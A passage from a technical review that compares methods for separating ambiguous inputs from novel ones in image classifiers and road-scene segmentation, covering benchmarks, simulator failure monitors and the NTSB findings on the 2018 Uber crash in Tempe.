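Weiss and colleagues then measured how well 16 detectors could tell normal images from ambiguous, corrupted and invalid ones. The corruptions didn't change the images' correct labels, and the invalid images were clothing shown to a digit classifier and digits shown to a clothing classifier. A detector meant to find only novel inputs should have a high AUROC for corrupted and invalid images, but no more than about 0.5 for ambiguous ones.

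| Detector | Digits: ambiguous | Digits: corrupted | Digits: invalid | Clothing: ambiguous | Clothing: corrupted | Clothing: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Total entropy of a 20-network ensemble | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Mutual information of the same ensemble | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis-based score | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
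| Autoencoder's rebuilding error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Softmax entropy was much better at finding ambiguous digits than invalid images. An entropy threshold low enough to catch most of the clothing would probably also flag nearly all the ambiguous digits. The Mahalanobis-based score was better at finding invalid images than ambiguous digits, which supports DDU's use of two separate scores.

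The Mahalanobis result of 0.31 means that ambiguous digits usually looked more typical than normal ones. This may be because an autoencoder produces smoother, more uniform images than real handwriting. If so, the test has a weakness, because a classifier could learn that smooth images have uncertain labels and give them high entropy just for being smooth. The test did not include clear digits made by the same generator, which would have shown how much this matters.

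Mutual information separated ambiguous digits from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.84, the same as for corrupted digits, although in theory it should ignore ambiguity. Small disagreements between networks may be enough to cause this. If one network gives an ambiguous digit probabilities of 60% and 40% for two classes, and another gives it 40% and 60%, the mutual information is 0.029 bits. If they give a clear digit 99% and 1%, and 98% and 2%, it is only 0.001 bits. The difference is tiny, but AUROC depends only on which value is larger. On images of clothing, mutual information came closer to the theory, with an AUROC of 0.57 for ambiguous images, but it was also worse at finding invalid ones.

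The autoencoder trained on digits detected clothing as invalid almost perfectly, but the one trained on clothing failed to detect digits as invalid. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this is because a network trained to rebuild detailed images can also rebuild simple ones. A developer who tested only the first case would have missed this failure.

The researchers report that their findings held for four network designs, but their detailed tables give the same averages for all four, so readers cannot check the claim.

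### Toy shapes, lung nodules and street scenes

Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, tested networks that label every point in an image. They asked four questions:

- Do aleatoric scores capture ambiguity?
- Do epistemic scores capture ambiguity?
- Do epistemic scores capture novelty?
- Do aleatoric scores capture novelty?

If the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated, the answers should be yes, no, yes and no.

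The toy data consisted of three-dimensional images of spheres. To create ambiguity, the researchers blurred the edges of some spheres and simulated three raters who drew the outline in different places. The smallest outlined sphere was a tenth the size of the largest. The novel images showed cubes, spheres in new shades of grey and spheres partly outside the frame.

The lung data contained 901 nodules from CT scans, each outlined by four human raters, whose disagreements served as the measure of ambiguity. In one test, the networks trained on solid and partly solid nodules, and non-solid ones were novel. The overlap between the networks' outlines and the raters' outlines fell from 0.81 on the familiar types to 0.61 on the novel type. In another test, the networks trained on benign nodules, and malignant ones were novel.

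For street scenes, the networks trained on images from the video game GTA5, and photographs of real streets from the Cityscapes collection served as the novel inputs. The researchers created ambiguity by changing the labels of roads, sidewalks, people, cars and vegetation with probability one third. For example, "car" became "car 2", a class that looks exactly the same, so the best possible prediction for a car was 67% "car" and 33% "car 2".

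Kahl and colleagues summarise their answers as follows.

| Question | Toy shapes | Lung nodules | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do aleatoric scores capture ambiguity? | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Do epistemic scores capture ambiguity? | No | Often yes | No |
| Do epistemic scores capture novelty? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do aleatoric scores capture novelty? | Depends on the ambiguity in the data | Partially | Mostly not |

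The next table gives the AUROCs of a five-network ensemble for telling novel images from familiar ones. Each image gets the score of its most uncertain patch.

| Test | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy shapes, no ambiguity | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Toy shapes, ambiguity in training only | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Toy shapes, ambiguity in training and among familiar test images | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
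| Lung nodules, new texture | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Lung nodules, malignant | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street scenes | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

The toy results show most clearly that ambiguous inputs cause false alarms. Without ambiguous test images, all three scores worked equally well. When the researchers added blurred spheres to the familiar test images, the performance of total entropy fell from 0.94 to chance, while that of mutual information fell only to 0.85. The training data was the same in both tests, so the drop came from the test images.

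Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also helped a great deal with street scenes. Total entropy was usually higher for familiar game scenes than for novel photographs, but mutual information distinguished the two well. The AUROC for total entropy depended on how the researchers reduced each uncertainty map to one number, and it rose from 0.33 to 0.72 when they summed over the whole image. The AUROC for mutual information stayed at about 0.90.

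Not every epistemic score did as well. On street scenes, disagreement between runs of one network with random parts switched off had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51, no better than chance. Disagreement between one network's predictions on flipped and noisy copies of each image had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94. Kahl and colleagues found that this second score measures novelty better than ambiguity, although two earlier papers had described it as a measure of ambiguity. It also requires less training than an ensemble because it uses only one network.

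Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped little on lung nodules. Total entropy was as good as mutual information at finding malignant nodules. For new textures, mutual information had an AUROC 0.10 higher, but the test had only 42 familiar and 20 novel nodules. At that sample size, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.08.

Kahl and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty was high where the raters disagreed. The table gives the correlation between the uncertainty map and the map of rater disagreement on familiar images. One of the methods, a stochastic segmentation network, learns to produce several plausible outlines for the same image.

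| Score | Toy shapes | Lung nodules, texture test | Lung nodules, malignancy test | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, aleatoric | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Ensemble, epistemic | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| Stochastic network, aleatoric | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Stochastic network, epistemic | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

On toy shapes, epistemic scores had correlations of 0.51 and 0.80 with ambiguity, so the answer "no" for them is generous. On lung nodules, the stochastic network's epistemic score matched the raters' disagreement better than its aleatoric score did. Raters disagreed mostly at the edges, where the network tended to be uncertain anyway.

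Kahl and colleagues conclude that separation works on simulated data but does not necessarily carry over to real data. The street scenes fit this conclusion because their ambiguity was artificial, although the photographs were real. The lung nodules were the only data with natural ambiguity, and separation was least successful on them.

### Do the two scores measure different things?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods on a larger scale, mostly on ImageNet. Twelve produce a distribution over predictions, which a formula can split into an aleatoric and an epistemic score. For all twelve, the two scores ranked images in a similar order, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. Scores that measured different things, however, should often rank images differently.

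Some correlation between the two scores is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, so epistemic uncertainty about them is also higher. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. An epistemic score may still be useful for finding novel inputs even when the correlation is high. Most familiar photographs are clear and get low values on both scores, which may raise the correlation without changing either score for a novel image.

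The researchers therefore also tested how well the methods performed each task. For ambiguity, they compared each method's scores with disagreement between human annotators. Almost all the methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement, and none stood out. For novelty, they used photographs with added corruptions that reduced the networks' accuracy by 27%. DDU did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675, although it had done well on small photographs in its developers' own tests. Corruptions are an imperfect test of novelty, since blurring a photograph can also make it ambiguous.

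A version of the Mahalanobis distance did best on the novelty task, and its scores were unrelated to annotators' disagreement. Its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15, so Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using the two together. However, it was the only method tuned on the same corruptions used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger.

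They repeated the tests on CIFAR-10. For nine of the 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet. A developer therefore can't rely on results from small photographs to choose a method for large ones.

Later work has produced mixed results. *Position* (2025), which reviews earlier tests, reports that aleatoric and epistemic scores were about equally good at detecting novel inputs and at predicting annotators' disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) estimated the two kinds of uncertainty with different methods, but their rank correlation still reached 0.91 in one model.

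By contrast, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.048 between its aleatoric and epistemic scores across 21,324 detections in pedestrian-tracking video. A low correlation alone does not show that the scores are meaningful, since a score made of random noise would also have one. The paper offers some evidence that they are, because the aleatoric score was higher when the box drawn around a person was less accurate, and the epistemic score was lower for larger models. Neither result shows directly that the scores identify ambiguous or novel inputs.

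*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests a network designed to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Its epistemic score was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while its aleatoric score was almost the same for both. The aleatoric score matched human disagreement only on datasets whose labels recorded that disagreement. A hospital with one diagnosis per scan might therefore need several doctors to label the same scans before such a network could learn which ones are ambiguous.

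### Detectors that learn to recognise the test set

The Mahalanobis detector that lost its advantage on stronger corruptions is an example of a wider problem. Some developers fit a detector using examples of novel inputs, then test it on other images from the same collection. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) points out that the detector may only have learned to recognise that collection. The paper compares the usual test with a stricter one, in which none of the images used to fit the detector come from the test collection. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

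| What the developer fits using novel images | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, stricter test | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, chosen on a separate validation collection | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| A linear combination of 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| A linear combination of all the network's features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

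On ImageNet, fitting all the features seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.098, but only 0.025 of that gain remained in the stricter test. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 0.137 turned into a loss of 0.061 in the same test. Choosing a single constant on a separate collection did not inflate the results.

For linear detectors, a formula predicts the size of the effect. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average features of the tested novel collection and those of familiar images, measured relative to the usual spread. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $\Delta$ and the average of the same differences for the other novel collections. The stricter test then reduces the separation between novel and familiar images by

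$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \, (1 - \cos\theta).$$

If all novel collections differ from familiar images in the same direction, the angle $\theta$ is zero and there is no loss. If $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is 2 and $\theta$ is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 2 standard deviations to 1, which lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. Across 274 combinations of detector and network, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

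Scores such as entropy and mutual information avoid this problem because they use no novel examples, but it does affect estimates of how much detectors could improve. Part of the gap that Balachandran found between existing detectors and classifiers trained on novel inputs may exist because the classifiers learned to recognise particular collections. If so, no detector could close that part of the gap for novel inputs from a new source.

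A similar problem could arise with ambiguous images, which Lee and Kang did not test. If every ambiguous image in a test comes from one generator, a detector may respond to traces of the generator instead of to ambiguity. The street scenes avoid this because the researchers changed only the labels.

### From the laboratory to real inputs

Built-in ambiguity lets researchers change one thing at a time, which is how the toy shapes could show that ambiguous inputs cause false alarms. But the researchers also choose how many of the familiar inputs are ambiguous, and the AUROC depends on that choice. If a share $a$ of familiar inputs is ambiguous, the overall AUROC for detecting novel inputs is

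$$(1 - a)\,A_{\text{clear}} + a\,A_{\text{ambiguous}},$$

where $A_{\text{clear}}$ and $A_{\text{ambiguous}}$ are the AUROCs for separating novel inputs from clear and ambiguous familiar ones. Suppose these are 0.95 and 0.50. In a test set where half the familiar inputs are ambiguous, the overall AUROC is 0.73. In a clinic where 10% are ambiguous, it is 0.91. A laboratory test that reports both figures lets a clinic calculate the result for its own patients, provided the clinic knows how many of its scans are ambiguous and the detector performs as well on them as on the test images.

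Identifying ambiguous scans is difficult. Mucsányi and colleagues used only two datasets because they knew of no other large ones with several annotations per image. Annotators can also disagree because one of them made a mistake or lacked expertise, which doesn't make an image ambiguous to an ideal expert. Four raters may outline a nodule differently only because they have different habits.

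## Tests on road scenes and in driving simulators

Driving systems often use semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, person or another known class. Ambiguous pixels are common in street images because every object has an edge. A pixel at the edge of a parked car, for example, may cover part of the car and part of the road behind it, so both labels fit. This makes street scenes a demanding test for a detector that should flag only novel objects.

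Most of this research starts from Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training images of streets in German cities, labelled with 19 classes. None of these classes covers dogs, so a network trained on Cityscapes has to give a dog's pixels some other label. In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) show a dog that a network labelled as road, which would give a vehicle no reason to stop. A novelty detector scores each pixel separately and should flag the whole dog and nothing else.

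### Where false alarms gather

Simple detectors are poor at telling novel inputs from ambiguous ones. In an early test, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, flagged pixels whose largest softmax probability was low. Most were at the borders between objects, on small objects or in distant parts of the scene, all of which appear in most training images.

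Borders are hard to label because most networks work at a quarter of the image's resolution or less and cannot place an edge exactly. Distant and dark regions hold too little information. Some labels also overlap. A low sidewalk looks like a road, and the same structure could be a fence, a wall or part of a building. Annotators labelled some small transport vehicles as cars and others as trucks.

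Bevandić and colleagues argue that this uncertainty comes only from imperfect labelling and scoring. Clearer rules would settle whether a small van is a car or a truck, but a dark region would remain ambiguous because rules cannot restore details that the camera did not record.

Their remedy was a second network trained only to tell road scenes from ImageNet photographs. Because it never learns the street labels, confusion between fences and walls does not affect it. They tested it on WildDash, a set of difficult driving images that also includes a few images of other things, such as rooms and random noise. The second network had an average precision of 96%, compared with 18% for the largest softmax probability. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly novel, averaged over all detection rates.

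The test was fairly easy, since whole images were novel. When the researchers pasted animals into street scenes, a detector trained on whole images missed every animal in their published examples, and they had to retrain it with pasted objects. Another version, whose road images for training all came from Cityscapes, flagged 94% of the pixels in Vistas, a more varied collection of street scenes, as novel. All the Cityscapes images were taken with one camera, so the network had probably learned to recognise that camera. Lee and Kang found a similar problem in detectors fitted to particular collections.

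### What the benchmarks leave out

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, created the first public benchmark for this task. In one part, they pasted animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes images. Another part, Lost & Found, has photographs of real obstacles on the road, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. They counted an object as novel only if it fit none of the Cityscapes classes, so they left out scenes in which the obstacle was a child or a bicycle.

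A third part also uses pasted objects, which the researchers replace every three months with new ones from the web. Between March and June 2019, they also made the pasting more realistic, and the average precision of one feature-density detector fell from 79% to 42%. The detector may have been responding partly to traces of the pasting.

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) used only real photographs in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Their anomaly track has 100 images with 26 types of novel object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. Their obstacle track has 327 images with 31 types of object on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. They added the second track partly because class boundaries are fuzzy. A rickshaw may or may not count as a kind of car, but it is an obstacle if it blocks the road.

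Both benchmarks exclude some pixels from scoring. In the pasted images, Blum and colleagues exclude background pixels that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled, because these might be borderline novel. Chan and colleagues exclude ambiguous cases from the anomaly track and everything outside the road from the obstacle track. The table uses their pixel count and includes LostAndFound-NoKnown, a larger selection from the same source as the Fishyscapes photographs.

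| Test set | Novel pixels | Familiar pixels | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (validation images) | 0.23% | 81.1% | 18.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 13.8% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 0.12% | 39.1% | 60.8% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 0.12% | 15.3% | 84.6% |

These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they also remove many of the pixels most likely to cause false alarms. In the obstacle track, a detector could flag every fence, wall and distant building without lowering its score. Borders between familiar objects still count in Fishyscapes and the anomaly track, but the main scores don't separate false alarms there from those elsewhere. A developer therefore can't tell from these scores how often a detector mistakes ambiguous pixels for novel ones.

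Researchers built MUAD, a set of computer-generated street scenes, to study different kinds of uncertainty separately. Bad weather in the scenes should raise aleatoric uncertainty, and objects from classes the network was not trained on should raise epistemic uncertainty. However, bad weather is an imperfect test of ambiguity, because fog is also novel to a network trained only on clear days.

### What an error rate means in one frame

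In all these road tests, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold at which a detector flags 95% of novel pixels. Jung and colleagues tested "max logit", a detector that flags pixels whose largest raw score is low, on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images and measured an FPR95 of 38%.

A frame of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels with the average mix in the table has about 1.7 million familiar pixels and 4,800 novel ones. At an FPR95 of 38%, the detector would correctly flag about 4,600 of the novel pixels and wrongly flag about 650,000 familiar ones.

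A vehicle that treated all of these pixels as unknown would lose much of its view of the street. Jung and colleagues measured this loss on ordinary Cityscapes images. They scored how well the network's regions overlapped the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The network scored 80 without a detector. When the detector's threshold was set to catch 95% of the novel pixels in Lost & Found, the score fell to 26 with max logit and 19 with the largest softmax probability.

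Chan and colleagues also counted whole objects in the obstacle track, with each detector's threshold set to balance misses and false alarms.

| Detector | False objects in 327 images | False objects per image | Obstacles missed, out of 388 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 1,503 | 4.6 | 326 |
| Maximized entropy (a form of outlier exposure) | 158 | 0.5 | 177 |

Some of these errors are badly drawn outlines of real obstacles. A flagged region counts as false unless more than half of it lies on an obstacle, and an obstacle counts as missed unless its overlap with the flagged region is above 50%. At ten frames a second, the better detector would still produce about five false objects a second, though many would be repeated detections of the same patch of road.

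Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, criticise the benchmark's scoring for picking the best threshold using the correct answers, which a manufacturer would rarely have in large numbers. They also object that it discards flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels, which hides scattered false alarms and gives detectors no credit for finding very small obstacles.

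### Rescaling scores by class

Max logit raises many false alarms because its scores have a different range for each class. Suppose pixels that the network labels as road have an average score of 20 with a standard deviation of 2, while pixels it labels as train have an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 3. A dog that the network labels as road might score 14. That is low for road but above the average for train, so a single threshold that flags the dog would also flag most train pixels.

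Jung and colleagues correct for this with Standardized Max Logits, which works as follows:

1. For each class $c$, engineers calculate the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the largest raw score over all training pixels that the network assigns to that class.
2. For a new pixel with largest raw score $L$ and predicted class $c$, the system computes
$$S = \frac{L - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$
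In the invented example, the dog gets −3 and the ordinary train gets 0.
3. The system finds the borders where the predicted class changes. It replaces the scores of border pixels with the average of neighbouring scores from outside the border. It starts with a wide border and repeats this four times, working inwards.
4. The system smooths the remaining scores by averaging them over a wider area, then flags pixels with low values.

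The table shows how each step changed the result on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images.

| Version | FPR95 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Largest raw score | 38.1% | 18.8% |
| With class rescaling | 15.5% | 27.6% |
| With rescaling and border suppression | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| With rescaling, border suppression and smoothing | 14.5% | 36.6% |

Rescaling removed most of the false alarms. Border suppression lowered FPR95 by less than one percentage point but improved average precision more, which suggests that it helps mainly at stricter thresholds. It also depends on rescaling. When the researchers applied border suppression and smoothing to the raw scores, FPR95 rose by 2.6 points, because averaging scores from different classes makes little sense when their ranges differ.

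The full method raised the segmentation score at the 95% threshold from 26 to 69, but it would still flag about 250,000 familiar pixels in the example frame. On Road Anomaly, a set of 60 varied web photographs, its FPR95 was 50%. The method needs no retraining and took 75 milliseconds per image, compared with 61 for the network alone. Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing might erase very small obstacles.

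### Flagging pixels that fit no known class

Even after rescaling, a low largest score may mean either that two classes fit the pixel equally well or that none fits. *RbA* ("rejected by all"; Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) separates these cases by adding up the evidence for all the classes.

The method uses Mask2Former, a network that divides an image into regions and then labels each region. It contains a set of components called queries. Each query $n$ produces a mask, $M_n$, which gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1 for how strongly it belongs to the region, and a probability $P_n(k)$ that the region belongs to class $k$. The total evidence for class $k$ at a pixel is

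$$L_k = \sum_n P_n(k)\, M_n.$$

The novelty score is then

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_k \tanh(L_k),$$

where tanh is a function that keeps each class's contribution between 0 and 1. A score near zero means there is little evidence for any class, so the detector flags the pixel.

This works because most queries specialise in one class. When the researchers switched off every query but the one for a given class, the network still found that class about as well as before, except for rare classes such as trains, trucks and buses. Unlike softmax probabilities, the evidence for different classes does not have to sum to 1, so it can be low for every class at once.

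Nayal and colleagues found four typical patterns of evidence. The values in this table are invented to illustrate them.

| Pixel | Evidence by class | Largest value | RbA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Road 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.74 |
| Border | Road 0.45, sidewalk 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.84 |
| Ambiguous background | Fence 0.20, wall 0.20, building 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.59 |
| Novel object | Person 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.24 |

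A detector based on the largest value would flag the ambiguous background before the novel object. RbA ranks them correctly because it adds up the weak evidence for three classes. It would still miss a novel object that strongly resembled one known class, such as a statue that the network labels as a person.

The next table gives FPR95 for detectors that use the same Mask2Former network. For the detector in the last row, the researchers adjusted 0.2% of the network's parameters using street images with objects pasted in, a form of outlier exposure.

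| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Largest raw score | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| RbA | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| RbA with pasted objects in training | 6.3% | 6.9% |

On Lost & Found, RbA halved the false-alarm rate without training on any examples of novel objects. The choice of network also affected this rate, as max logit's FPR95 was 38% with the network Jung and colleagues used and 22% with the one used in the RbA test.

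RbA also depends on good features. When Nayal and colleagues replaced its feature extractor with ResNet-101, which Jung and colleagues had used, RbA's FPR95 on Lost & Found was 26% without pasted objects, worse than the 14.5% of Standardized Max Logits. Adding up evidence across classes is therefore not enough by itself to prevent false alarms.

The two papers' results differ on whether training with pasted objects harms ordinary segmentation. Nayal and colleagues found almost no change in their network's overlap score, but Shoeb and colleagues found that RbA lowered the score by 2.5 points.

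### Results in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Shoeb and colleagues compared published results for a set of detectors, five of which are in the table. UEM adds a separate module that compares how likely a pixel's features are among outliers with how likely they are among known classes. This comparison approximates the density ratio in the combined rejection rule. PixOOD uses no outliers.

| Detector | Obstacle track, average precision | Obstacle track, FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown, average precision | LostAndFound-NoKnown, FPR95 |
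|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA with outliers | 95.1% | 0.08% | 79.3% | 22.6% |
| UEM | 94.4% | 0.10% | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| PixOOD | 88.9% | 0.30% | 85.1% | 4.5% |
| Largest softmax probability | 15.7% | 16.6% | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Ensemble | 1.1% | 77.2% | 2.9% | 82.0% |

RbA had the lowest false-alarm rate in the obstacle track, but its rate on LostAndFound-NoKnown was almost 300 times as high. In a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel frame with each test's average share of road, it would flag about 660 familiar road pixels in the obstacle track and 72,000 in LostAndFound-NoKnown. LostAndFound-NoKnown is closer to Cityscapes in camera, lighting and location, so a large change in conditions can't explain the gap.

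Part of the explanation may be that FPR95 depends heavily on the hardest novel pixels. If a network is confident about slightly more than 5% of all novel pixels, the threshold has to be loose enough to flag some of those too, and it then also flags many familiar pixels. In an extreme case, LR, a detector built on a general-purpose segmentation model, was the best at finding whole objects on LostAndFound-NoKnown but had an FPR95 of 100% there.

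The ensemble did worst on both tests, even though in Kahl and colleagues' experiment disagreement within an ensemble had separated game scenes from street photographs well. Finding a small obstacle is a different task from recognising that a whole scene is unfamiliar. Shoeb and colleagues also describe the usual ensemble score as total entropy, which rises for ambiguous pixels as well as novel ones. But the largest softmax probability is also affected by both and did much better, so ambiguity can't be the only reason for the ensemble's poor results.

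Better features helped even simple scores. When Shoeb and colleagues computed softmax entropy with a network based on DINOv2, the FPR95 was 4.3% in the obstacle track and 14.9% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Training with outliers lowered both rates to about 1% but made ordinary segmentation slightly worse. The researchers ask whether objects still count as novel once a network has trained on similar ones. Current test sets contain too few types of object to test this.

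Newer methods have improved on RbA on at least one test, Road Anomaly. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists an FPR95 of 2.1% on that test for the detector OodDINO, compared with 4.9% for RbA. The paper's own method, which needs no extra training, had a rate of 62%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still used RbA as a standard comparison for its maps of novel regions. Other recent work adds information about the scene. *LARAD* (2026) uses the layout of the road, and *ReinSeg* (2026) looks for unusual objects in three dimensions.

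Speed is another obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues note that RbA and two similar methods rely on a feature extractor with about 200 million parameters, which they consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

### From stored images to driving

A detector could score perfectly on stored images without making driving safer. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how flagged objects affect a vehicle's planning, although an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo. Safety rules also limit what researchers can stage for a photograph, so the test scenes tend to be simple, with few moving or partly hidden obstacles. A detector that examines each frame separately may also flag an obstacle in one frame and miss it in the next, and scores on single images don't measure this inconsistency.

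In a simulator, the car's actions change the inputs it receives next. Researchers let a network drive the simulated car, add conditions such as rain or fog, and record when the car crashes or leaves the road. A second program, the monitor, has to give a warning before that happens.

Andrea Stocco and colleagues introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor for driving networks, in 2020. It uses an autoencoder trained on images from normal driving and warns when the autoencoder reconstructs new images poorly. Engineers set the warning threshold by fitting a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors from normal driving, so they can choose the false-alarm rate they expect without any examples of failures. Later monitors use disagreement within an ensemble or the driving network's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect its steering.

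Weiss and colleagues found, using images of digits and clothing, that an autoencoder trained on detailed images could also rebuild simpler ones. SelfOracle's score may have the same weakness. Thick fog removes detail from a scene, so an autoencoder might rebuild a foggy road well even if its training images included no fog.

These studies also differ from the tests on stored images in that the monitor succeeds by predicting driving failures, whether or not the input is novel. A warning in fog is a false alarm if the car drives on safely, even though the fog is novel, while a warning prompted by ambiguous lane markings is correct if the car then leaves the road. A monitor can therefore do well without separating ambiguity from novelty, though engineers who want to collect novel images for retraining would still need to know which of the two caused a warning.

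A warning must also come early enough. A car braking hard from 50 km/h on a dry road needs about two seconds to stop, so a warning one second before a collision can make the collision less severe but not prevent it. If a person has to take over, the warning must come even earlier. Earlier warnings are harder to give because the images may still look normal several seconds before a failure.

A monitor that makes one decision per second and wrongly gives a warning in 1% of normal seconds gives 36 false warnings per hour of normal driving. Simulator studies can make this problem seem less serious than it is, because researchers deliberately cause many failures in a short time. Even a monitor that predicted every failure would give about six false warnings for each correct one if failures happened every ten minutes, and about 36,000 if they happened every 1,000 hours.

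A monitor tuned in a simulator may not work on a real road. In the experiment with game scenes, networks trained on the game treated real photographs as novel, so such a monitor might warn constantly until engineers retrained it on real images. Researchers also choose which unusual conditions the simulator contains, so its results can't show how often real vehicles meet novel objects or whether confusion about them contributes to crashes.

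## Crash investigations and operating records of automated vehicles

Investigators' reports and company records describe scenes that no researcher chose or staged. The most detailed public example concerns a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software's classification of the woman changed from moment to moment.

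### The Tempe crash

The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
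| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moves along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the same two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moves along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
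| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. Without them it could not calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. Once the class had stayed the same for a fraction of a second, the software predicted movement again, but along the lane instead of across it.

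At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved about four metres towards the car's lane between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label. A record of her positions would have shown that she was crossing, however the software classified her. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, she was not at a crosswalk and Uber's design did not allow for people crossing elsewhere.

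The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back from braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a nonexistent hazard. The worry was reasonable, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and one false emergency in every 100 trips would have meant 500 needless emergency manoeuvres on this route alone. But the car covered about 19 metres during the pause, most of the distance left, and the operator got no alert until the pause ended.

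Without the pause, the car would still have braked gently. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. If a collision was unavoidable within those limits, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. A collision was already unavoidable within those limits when the pause began, so without it the operator would have heard the alert a second earlier.

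Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber's system had not disabled it. Volvo's system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that a strong response could have helped even that late.

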